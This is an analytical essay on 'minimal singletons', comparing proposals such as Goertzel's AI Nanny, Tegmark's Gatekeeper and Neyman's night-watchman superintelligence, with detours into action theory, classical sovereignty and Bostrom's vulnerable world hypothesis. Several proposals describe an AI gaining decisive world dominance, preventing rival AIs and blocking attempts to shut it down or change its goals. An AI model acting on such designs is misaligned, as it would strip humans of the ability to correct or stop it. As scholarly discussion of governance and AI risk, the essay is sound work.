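# The Core Functions of a Minimal Singleton and How to Tell Them Apart

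## What is a singleton, and what jobs have been proposed for a minimal one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The term let him discuss the long-term future without specifying what kind of agency would be in charge. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual domain) that no other entity could threaten or thwart.

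Some writers who worry about catastrophic technology want a minimal singleton, which would do a few jobs and leave everything else to states, firms and individuals. Four jobs recur in these proposals: threat blocking (stopping threats that could end or cripple humanity), rival prevention (stopping competing powers from arising), self-defence, and coordination (solving global coordination failures, where everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together).

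One reason to restrict a singleton is that an unrestricted one could turn out very badly. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom points out, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives. It might also last forever, if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. A small mandate limits what the singleton is supposed to do much more than what it could do, because a singleton has great power by definition.

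### Abilities, functions and mandates

Bostrom says a singleton would have two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Later in the same note, he calls the ability to solve global coordination problems an "essential property" that all singletons share. He thinks the concept is worth having because a species that can solve such problems may develop along a very different path from one that can't.

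The concept needs justifying because it covers some odd cases. Suppose the followers of a spreading moral code favour one another. Once enough people have joined, everyone else has an incentive to join too. If the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, even though nobody is in charge. A government ruling the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within its reach.

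Bostrom's definition therefore already includes two of the four candidate functions as abilities, since a singleton can protect its own existence (self-defence) and its supremacy (rival prevention). Coordination is part of the essential property. The definition leaves out threat blocking, so a machine could remain secure while a pandemic killed every human being and still be a singleton.

So the word "singleton" mostly describes what an agency can do, and describing what it is for takes three more terms. The first is *function*, which means a job defined by what counts as doing it successfully. Threat blocking succeeds if there is no existential catastrophe, usually defined as the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of most of its long-term potential. Rival prevention succeeds if no other agency becomes able to contest the singleton's position. Self-defence succeeds if nobody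 destroys, disables or rewrites the singleton without the authority to do so. Coordination succeeds if the parties reach an outcome that they all prefer to the one they would have reached separately.

A *lower-level power* is an ability or authority, such as monitoring, forcible interception or taxation, that a singleton uses to perform a function. Bostrom's second listed power seems to be mostly of this kind, since hardly anyone wants a world agency to tax people as an end in itself, and the same taxes could pay for any of the four jobs. A *mandate* is the set of functions that a singleton has authority to perform, together with their limits. If the singleton is a machine, writing its mandate is nearly the same as designing it, because its builders put the jobs into its goals.

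A minimal singleton is an agency that could do nearly anything but is permitted to do very little, and it keeps the abilities it does not use. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, treats this as an advantage because a singleton could tolerate novelty and experiment if it would still be able to intervene later, should some development turn malignant.

### Decisive strategic advantage

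One way for an agency to acquire abilities on this scale is to get far enough ahead of everyone else. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A group that could wreck civilisation, itself included, could still be far from ruling it, since ruling may require safety from both present and future attacks.

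An actor can also hold the advantage without using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been in a position to dominate the world. In 1946 it formally proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The article also reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting such a lead would not stop an artificial system. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI need not have that caution.

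A singleton could also form without anyone ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Values might converge, or states might build common institutions after a disaster, as they built the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars. The route affects who writes the singleton's mandate. A laboratory or government that is suddenly far ahead can choose the singleton's jobs alone, whereas states that create one by treaty have to bargain over every job.

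### Four proposals

Bostrom's sketch of a minimal singleton is only a few lines long. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might run a singleton so quietly that the inhabitants would hardly ever detect it. It could be merely "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", which might serve to guarantee security or "to administer some other minimal governmental tasks". He does not name the other tasks, which leaves the singleton's mandate almost entirely unspecified. He uses the sketch to rebut the assumption that any singleton must behave like a large human bureaucracy, rigid and inclined to expand its own powers, and for that he only needs a quiet one to be possible.

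His 2004 paper is more detailed. Bostrom worries there that unrestrained competition between digital minds might favour efficient drudges, or minds with no consciousness at all, over beings that enjoy their lives. He argues that only a singleton could prevent this in the long run, because any local power that protected the less efficient would lose out to powers that didn't. The singleton would need to have no external competitors and to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. Its tools could include separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and perhaps an outright ban on creating the most dangerous ones. Bostrom then says that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that does not significantly disrupt its inhabitants' lives. That may be right, but "minimalist" here refers to how little people would notice the singleton.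 Steering the evolution of all minds indefinitely would still be a very large job.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a much narrower one. His book *Life 3.0* contains twelve scenarios for a world after advanced AI, which Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises for Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute. In the Gatekeeper scenario, people build a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence are common, as are other technologies short of superintelligence. The Gatekeeper has no instruction to stop a nuclear war or an engineered plague, even if it easily could. Even this single job leaves technological progress "forever stymied", in Conn's summary, presumably because superintelligence would be the route to most further progress.

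Tegmark presents the Gatekeeper as a possibility, not a recommendation. Two other scenarios on his list show that the size of a mandate is different from how much it intrudes on people's lives. His Protector God hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, but it aims to maximise human happiness, which has no natural stopping point. In the scenario he names after Orwell's *1984*, a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. This is something close to the Gatekeeper's one job, but the state does it with lower-level powers that reach into everyone's life.

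The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine with wider duties and an end date. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that nobody can practically halt technological progress, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. But he thinks progress lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, while humans are losing the capacity to monitor technology and prevent disasters. He also thinks nobody knows how to bring about a good Singularity, the radical transformation he expects once machines vastly outthink people. He therefore suggests first building something easier, an AI Nanny that would keep the planet under control while people worked on that problem.

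The Nanny would be qualitatively about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Goertzel regards as only mildly superhuman. It would have connections to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, a massive contingent of robots, and access to the world's automated buildings, factories and cars. Its builders would give it these goals:

- a strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals;
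- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence;
- a duty to hand the world over, after 200 years at most, to an AI smarter than itself;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death, and the practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a duty to stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
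- a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.

Several of these items restrict how the Nanny works. Surprisingly, none is an instruction to protect humanity from catastrophe, which was Goertzel's reason for wanting a Nanny. Its job of blocking threats comes from the fifth item instead. The other goals include abolishing disease and involuntary death, so a designer pathogen would threaten them, as would almost any serious weapon. The fifth item is therefore a general licence to police technology, although it looks like a narrow safeguard for the machine.

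Rival prevention also comes in indirectly. Goertzel considers an objection from the AI theorist Steve Omohundro that any AI system would seek resources and power. He replies that the argument applies to an AI competing with rough equals. The Nanny would have no equals, because its goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the full 200 years. The whole scheme depends on that goal, but it isn't on the list.

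Goertzel says that the Nanny's 200-year limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved when time ran out, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, but if they solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also allows for a Nanny that might "forestall Singularity eternally", which abandons the handover. A permanent Nanny would do much the same work on any given day as a temporary one, but authorising it would be a very different decision.

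There is a separate dispute over whether a restricted machine is any easier to make safe. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in a 2012 paper that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in a fully "friendly" AI. Goertzel thinks the thorny problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would be instructed not to do. Even if he is right, someone still has to state the goals correctly, which he concedes is tough and has no perfect solution. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, a short list of duties does little to simplify the engineering, and the case for such a list has to rest on limiting power.

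In the most recent and most detailed proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines the United States and China racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). It arrives within a year or two of AI starting to take over important decisions, and developers have more or less learned to make such systems trustworthy. Neyman suggests that the leading powers agree by treaty to build one ASI responsible only for world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, preserves its monopoly on force, and does little else. Neyman applies this idea at the level of countries.

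Keeping the peace means stopping invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, while states still handle ordinary murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman accepts that real treaties contain compromises, perhaps including a regrettable exception for Taiwan to win China's agreement.

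The night watchman would also carry out minimally intrusive surveillance. It would prevent competing ASIs, either by stopping the training runs that might create them or by auditing the resulting systems. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow others more capability over time, which is how Neyman avoids the Gatekeeper's permanent ceiling. It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed when it was created. It would stop countries from making premature claims to space and prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI. Finally, it would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics", especially extortion.

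Neyman adds that a consensus of the world's major powers could amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. The rules would not name those powers, since the list may change over the next century. Countries could still form a world government if they did so without coercion. Neyman also considers dividing the night watchman's work among several systems.

One commenter on the post, who had independently developed a similar idea called Guardian AI, argued that the job gets harder with each addition. In this commenter's view, the core job is preventing other powerful AIs, and also preventing self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses is probably necessary and probably feasible, but general peacekeeping is much harder. Another commenter noted that the possibility of war as a last resort currently shapes international bargaining. If the night watchman rules out war, another fallback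 must replace it, and that fallback will largely decide who gets what. On Earth, it might be existing property rights without war. In space, where nobody owns anything yet, there is no obvious fallback, and choosing one could mean settling up front the questions Neyman hoped to postpone. This seems right, and it suggests that a peacekeeper's mandate cannot be wholly neutral about the kind of peace that results.

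### Counting the jobs

The table compares each proposal with the four candidate functions. "Ability only" means that a singleton can, by definition, perform the function, but the proposal includes no clear instruction to do so.

| Proposal | Threat blocking | Rival prevention | Self-defence | Coordination | Jobs outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle enforcer | Perhaps, as "security" | Ability only | Ability only | Ability only | Other "minimal governmental tasks", unnamed |
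| AI Nanny | The purpose of the scheme, but only implicit in the goals | Yes, for 200 years or longer | Yes: fixed goals, and a ban on technologies that would obstruct it | Not among the goals | Abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity |
| Gatekeeper | Only threats from a second superintelligence | Yes, its single goal | Unstated, though the job presupposes it | No | None |
| Night watchman | Yes: bioterrorism, genocide, major war | Yes, by prevention or audit | Yes, except for agreed changes | Partly, by averting wars that leave both sides worse off | Banning underhanded bargaining; perhaps space claims and lock-in |

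Preventing rivals is the only function that all the detailed proposals share. This fits an argument that the other functions all reduce to keeping supremacy, but it could equally be because a singleton with a rival is no longer a singleton and can't do any of its jobs reliably.

The last column is harder to interpret. Goertzel's mandate against disease and scarcity looks like an addition to the security role, since his Nanny would have to go on curing diseases even if nobody were hostile and no disease threatened more than a few lives. A commenter under his article argued that abundance is itself a security measure, because people who have everything they need have little reason to unleash destructive technology, but Goertzel does not present it that way.

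A ban on extortion is hard to justify in the same way. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to publish a pile of drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. No one's survival is at stake, and the threat isn't a coordination failure, because the extorter comes out ahead. One commenter objected that most negotiation uses leverage, so the ban would be hard to define and few states would accept it. If the ban belongs in a minimal mandate at all, it needs a separate justification, such as fairness between the parties.

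Space claims are the most awkward case because Bostrom and Neyman would have a singleton intervene there for different reasons. Bostrom lists a colonisation race among the coordination problems that a singleton would solve, since the rush would burn up resources that all the racers could have used. Neyman objects that the claims would be illegitimate. If England in 1700 had signed a treaty with the other major powers, trading parts of Canada for the rest of the galaxy, nobody today should honour it, because the signatories did not speak for future people and had no idea what they were giving away. If all the major powers now agreed on an orderly and efficient division of space, Bostrom's reason for intervening would disappear but Neyman's would remain. Until then, a singleton acting on either reason might stop exactly the same probes. Whether it would be performing one function or two depends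 on whether functions are distinguished by what the singleton does or by what would count as success.

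## What makes two functions different, rather than one function described twice?

Philosophers of action have a similar puzzle. One movement of a person's arm can have many effects and many true descriptions, and it isn't obvious how many things the person has done.

### One act under several descriptions

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison and has told him so. The man moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household. Anscombe asks whether he is performing four actions or one.

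She answers that there is one action with four descriptions. In these circumstances, moving his arm up and down with his fingers round the handle is operating the pump, which is replenishing the supply, which is poisoning the household. Each is a means to the next. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, quotes her conclusion that we can speak equally well of four intentions or of one, the last in the series.

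Descriptions still matter on this view, because a person can act intentionally under one description and not under another. Anscombe's pump also clicks out a rhythm. If someone asks the man why he is tapping it out, and he replies that he didn't realise he was, God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* explains that he is tapping it out, but not intentionally.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints an example he first published in 1963. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson says that this person need not have done four things, but only one, which has four descriptions. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but wanting to turn on the light was no reason to alert the prowler. So a reason explains an action only under certain descriptions,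 even if there is just one action.

Davidson later offered a general rule that two descriptions pick out the same event if and only if all the causes and effects match. In the introduction to the collection, he concedes to the philosopher W. V. Quine that the rule was circular because it took the existence of events for granted.

Alvin Goldman counts acts differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). For Goldman, an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, such as the property of flipping a switch. Turning on a light is a different property, so it is a different act, and each of Anscombe's four descriptions describes a different act. Pfeifer, who defends Davidson's side, sets out Goldman's main arguments. In one, Donald pulls a trigger and kills Alvin. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Alvin caused the gun to fire.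 If the two acts have different effects, they are two events by Davidson's own rule.

Goldman's other argument relies on the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so the flipping and the turning-on must be two acts. Another difficulty, which Davidson himself raised, is that a poisoner's victim may die long after the poisoning, so it is hard to see how the poisoning and the killing could be the same event.

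I don't think these arguments settle the matter. A defender of Davidson can reply that "killing Alvin" is merely an odd name for the pull of a trigger, and that we use "by" to explain how one action came to fit a second description. Intuition doesn't help much either. *Act Individuation* reports experiments in which people's counts of actions varied with whether the outcomes were morally good or bad. Something similar could easily happen with functions. A person who dislikes the idea of a singleton might see a long list of powers, while a supporter might see one modest job.

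### What to count functions by

Counting functions doesn't require settling this dispute. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby separates a person's action from the things the person does. If Mary flips a switch and the light comes on, she performs one action but does two things, flipping the switch and turning on the light. A function is more like a thing done than an action, since other people could do it on other days with other equipment. So one can agree with Davidson that a singleton performs a single action when it stops a space probe, and still ask how many functions it was performing.

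Anscombe's pump example shows how two functions can differ even when the actions are the same. Anscombe imagines a man who knows he is pumping poisoned water into a household's cistern, but says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. A conspirator committed to the poisoning would make the same movements, and the household would die in either case. But if the poison had been too weak, the first man would still have done his job, because the cistern was full, while the conspirator would have failed.

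There are at least four ways to tell functions apart. One is by goal, the further purpose that a job serves. This merges too many functions, because different jobs often serve the same ultimate purpose. A poisoner and a tax inspector may both want good government, for example. If a singleton's builders said that everything it does is for humanity's long-term flourishing, its mandate would have a single item that permitted almost anything.

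Functions can also be distinguished by trigger, the kind of event that sets the agent to work, but triggers and functions don't match one to one. A factory fire creates work for both the fire brigade and arson investigators, and the brigade's job has many other triggers.

Counting functions by the means used has the same problem. Police can use a patrol car to chase a burglar or take a lost child home, and firefighters perform the same function whether they use water or foam. Lower-level powers such as monitoring and taxation are therefore a poor guide to how many functions a singleton has.

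The remaining criterion is the success condition, the state of affairs that counts as having done the job. The poisoning succeeds if the household dies, whether or not better rulers follow. This criterion is the best of the four because it separates the hired hand from the conspirator without treating every rewording as a new function. It also provides a working test. Two functions are distinct if an agent could succeed at the first while failing at the second, and vice versa.

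By this test, the dispute over space claims involves two functions, even if both require stopping the same probe on the same day. An orderly division of the galaxy among today's major powers would satisfy Bostrom but not Neyman. An agreement that properly represented everyone, including future people, might leave space open to all comers, who then raced for it wastefully. That would meet Neyman's objection but not Bostrom's.

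By contrast, "prevent human extinction" and "make sure there are always some humans" are one function described twice, because nobody could do either without doing the other.

The test has to be applied in both directions because one function may contain another. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She was sentenced to ten years for manslaughter, and seven years each for possessing a deadly weapon and for possessing one with intent to injure. Beardsley wondered how the two possession charges could be distinct crimes if there weren't two distinct actions. A person can possess a weapon without intending to injure anyone, but can't possess it with that intent without possessing it, so the more serious offence contains the lesser one. Functions can be related in the same way, and a mandate that includes the larger function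 already includes the smaller one.

Two functions should count as different if one could conceivably be fulfilled without the other, even by luck. Suppose a country never trains any doctors and, by extraordinary luck, nobody falls ill. The population is healthy without any medical training, so keeping people healthy and training doctors are different functions. Whether a real country could manage one without the other is a separate question about how the world works.

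The test is also too easy to pass. Stopping engineered plagues and deflecting asteroids come out as two functions, but so do stopping plagues in Europe and stopping plagues in Asia. The test can show that two functions are distinct, but not that a list should include both. That requires a reason to authorise one without the other, or to put different limits on them. People might well want a singleton that could deflect asteroids without having powers over biology, but it is hard to see why anyone would want one that stopped plagues only in Europe.

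### Identity, necessary means and practical inseparability

Someone who says that two functions "come to the same thing" might mean that they are identical, so a mandate that lists both lists one function twice. But they might only mean that one function is a necessary means to the other, so that nobody in the actual world could succeed at the second without performing the first. In that case, the authority to perform the means should go only as far as the end requires. Or they might mean that the functions are practically inseparable, that is, distinct but unworkable to assign to different holders. The one holder then has two jobs, and each may need its own limits.

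All three claims have defenders in the classical literature on sovereignty, the supreme authority within a state. The French jurist Jean Bodin came closest to claiming that the functions are identical. In 1566 he listed five functions of sovereignty: creating magistrates, making law, declaring war and peace, hearing final appeals, and deciding on life or death where the law prescribed death. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sovereignty, Theory of*, by the time of his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576) he treated lawmaking as the sole function, one that included the rest.

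Bodin's claim in the tenth chapter of his first book is a little weaker than strict identity. He says that the power to make and unmake law includes the others, such as deciding on war, hearing last appeals, appointing the great officers of state, taxing, and regulating the coinage. He still discusses several of them separately because he thinks "law" is an imprecise word. He uses it broadly himself, for any rightful command of the sovereign that concerns all subjects or deals with general matters, so a declaration of war can count as a law.

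This is plausible as a claim about who has the right to decide, but it fails as a claim about jobs. A ruler could make excellent laws that everyone obeyed and still lose every war, or win the wars and leave the laws in chaos. Bodin reduced several rights to one, but there were still several jobs to do. It would be easy to make the same mistake about a singleton by arguing that it has only one function because all it ever does is issue commands that nobody can resist.

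Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) argues that some functions are necessary means to others. Its eighteenth chapter lists about a dozen rights of the sovereign, including commanding the army, judging disputes, raising money and deciding which doctrines people may teach. Hobbes calls these rights "incommunicable, and inseparable", and defends this by describing what would happen if a sovereign gave one away. Without the army, the courts would be useless because nobody would carry out their judgments. Without the power to raise money, the army would be useless. Without control of doctrines, fear of spirits would drive people into rebellion. Hobbes blames the English Civil War on a widespread opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers.

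Hobbes treats the sovereign's rights as distinct, and he thinks some of a ruler's powers are inessential. He says the sovereign can transfer the power to coin money, manage the estates of infant heirs, or buy first in markets, and still protect the subjects. Bodin, by contrast, considers coinage part of lawmaking and thinks rulers should never grant it to a subject. He is less strict about taxation. He accepts that only a sovereign may impose a tax, but he doesn't think taxation is essential to a state, since by one account France had levied none before Louis IX. Hobbes considers the power to raise money essential because a sovereign without it soon has no army.

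Hobbes's procedure of taking away one power at a time and checking whether the job still gets done is a good way to find a minimal mandate, but I am less sure of his results. He assumes that if someone else held the army, they would not reliably enforce the courts' judgments, and even says that command of the militia alone makes its holder sovereign. Modern states that divide government into branches are some evidence against this, since their courts command no army and officials mostly enforce their rulings anyway.

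He also holds that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means, and that the sovereign judges what the means are. By this reasoning, keeping the peace comes to include examining books before anyone may publish them. A singleton with a mandate to prevent catastrophe could reason the same way. When someone claims that a power is a necessary means, it matters a great deal whether anyone other than the holder is allowed to check.

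In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) distinguishes the executive power, which carries out a society's laws among its own members, from what he calls the federative power, which covers war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders. He says that the two are "really distinct in themselves" yet "hardly to be separated" in practice. They easily pass the success-and-failure test, because a state can keep order at home while its allies desert it, or manage its alliances well while failing to control theft at home.

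Locke wants to keep the executive and federative powers together because both need the force of the society. If independent people held the two powers, that force would be under different commands, which sooner or later would cause "disorder and ruin". His argument rests entirely on this shared need, and unlike Hobbes, he doesn't claim that either power is useless without the other. The argument would therefore lose most of its strength if each power could have adequate forces of its own that were unlikely to clash. It also applies only to holders who could act separately, and Locke doesn't object to dividing the work if one of them is subordinate to the other.

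Two powers held by the same people may still need different rules. Locke thinks standing laws can direct the executive, because the laws that govern subjects can be in place before the subjects act. The federative power covers dealings with foreigners, and its use depends on what the foreigners do, so he leaves it largely to the prudence of whoever holds it. In *Locke on the Federative*, the legal scholar Thomas Poole (2017) credits Locke with identifying a distinct legal category, but objects that pairing it with the executive obscures its legal side and leaves foreign affairs almost entirely to the ruler's discretion. Poole points out that "federative" comes from the Latin word for a pact. Locke's central case is making agreements, and one would expect law to apply to those.

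A singleton with several jobs could have a similar problem. It might need wide discretion to act against people who build weapons in secret, but very little to enforce a treaty whose terms everyone can read. Unless its mandate set separate limits for the two jobs, it could easily come to use the same wide discretion when enforcing the treaty.

### A police force and its stations

Suppose a town's police force has to prevent crime and protect its own stations. It succeeds at the first if the town's crime rate stays low, and at the second if nothing destroys the stations or puts them out of use. If the force barricaded every officer inside the stations, the stations would be safe, but burglars could rob the town's houses. If a mob burned down a station while the rest of the force kept up its patrols, the crime rate could still stay low. The force can succeed at either job and fail at the other,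 so these are two functions.

A badly chosen success condition can make two distinct functions look like one. Suppose that success at preventing crime meant no crime at all. Burning down a station is a crime, so the mob's attack would now count as a failure both to prevent crime and to protect the stations. Protecting the stations could then seem to be just a part of preventing crime. The two functions are still distinct, because an electrical fault can burn down a station without any crime being committed.

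Protecting stations might still be a necessary means to preventing crime, since a force that lost all of its stations would have no cells, no radio room and nowhere to keep evidence, and would probably soon lose control of the town. But that only shows that the force needs some stations, most of the time. If protecting them is purely a means, the force should give up a station whenever the officers guarding it would prevent more crime elsewhere. If it's a function in its own right, the force has some reason to keep officers at the station even when moving them would reduce crime. People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether to give up a station, because they had given the force different mandates.

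The two jobs don't seem to need the same holder. The town could hire a security firm to guard the buildings, which would probably work well against vandals and drunks. But guards who could hold off a well-armed gang could also lock the police out of their own stations, and the town would then have two armed forces and a reason to worry about what would happen if they disagreed. The case for keeping both jobs with the police therefore depends on how dangerous the attackers are.

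## What does blocking catastrophic threats require?

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

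His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is a world order with three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to act illegally, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
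- Limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. The world has many actors, both people and states, with a recognisably human spread of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

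An event devastates civilisation, in this sense, if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by at most 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is still well short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom set it there because he wanted to know how bad the default outcome must be to justify drastic remedies, and even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

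Nick Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. According to LessWrong's page on the hypothesis, Bertrand Russell arguably expressed an early version of it in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he complains that many people in the technology world believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but that nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found that rifles and nuclear bombs were about equal and that the heavier weapons needed big support teams.

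This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the trend already exists. It is weaker evidence about black balls, which might arrive without any trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coat of oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how people could learn very little about the next discovery from a long, safe history.

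### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type 1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but others would soon have had the same idea. In a large population, hundreds of people would each want to destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and they wouldn't need to cooperate to do it.

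The easier an attack is to carry out, the less destructive it has to be to count as a catastrophic threat. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ in that year that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

A Type 2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. One example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because nobody could reliably find their missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and the other would have been destroyed. Even a government that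 didn't want war would then have had reason to strike first if it feared the other was about to.

The harm can also take the form of a gamble. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone who will take the risk.

In a Type 2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined damage is devastating. One example is "worse global warming", a hypothetical in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so emissions that would have warmed the Earth by 3°C instead warm it by 15°C or 20°C.

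A Type 0 vulnerability is a technology whose discovery accidentally devastates civilisation because of a hidden risk. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

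In a Type 0 case, the key actors would proceed even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. Bostrom therefore classes Type 0 as bad luck. He thinks an accident caused by rivalry would fit better under Type 2a. In 1942, for example, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Suppose they had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The leaders of the American bomb project would have liked to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom admits that real cases may be mixed. For example, countries may fund particle accelerators partly to compete for prestige.

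### Stopping individuals

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, then to survive, a state would have to notice and stop anyone who began preparing an attack. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because some attackers would accept capture or death. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is such an attacker, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

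Another approach is to reduce the number of people in the apocalyptic residual. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, so limiting totalitarian movements would make everyone safer. His main illustration comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The mechanism is believable, but a novel isn't evidence of how large that fraction is.

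The benefit would probably also be modest. A future technology might require anywhere from one willing destroyer to thousands, and nobody knows how many. Halving the number of willing destroyers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten, this would avert disaster in about 7 or 8 per cent of cases, which is close to Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. Ćirković offers his idea as an addition to policing, not a replacement, and it makes sense in that role, especially because it would also make a surveillance system less likely to fall into the wrong hands.

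Bostrom illustrates sufficient policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", which he describes using deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or police unit.

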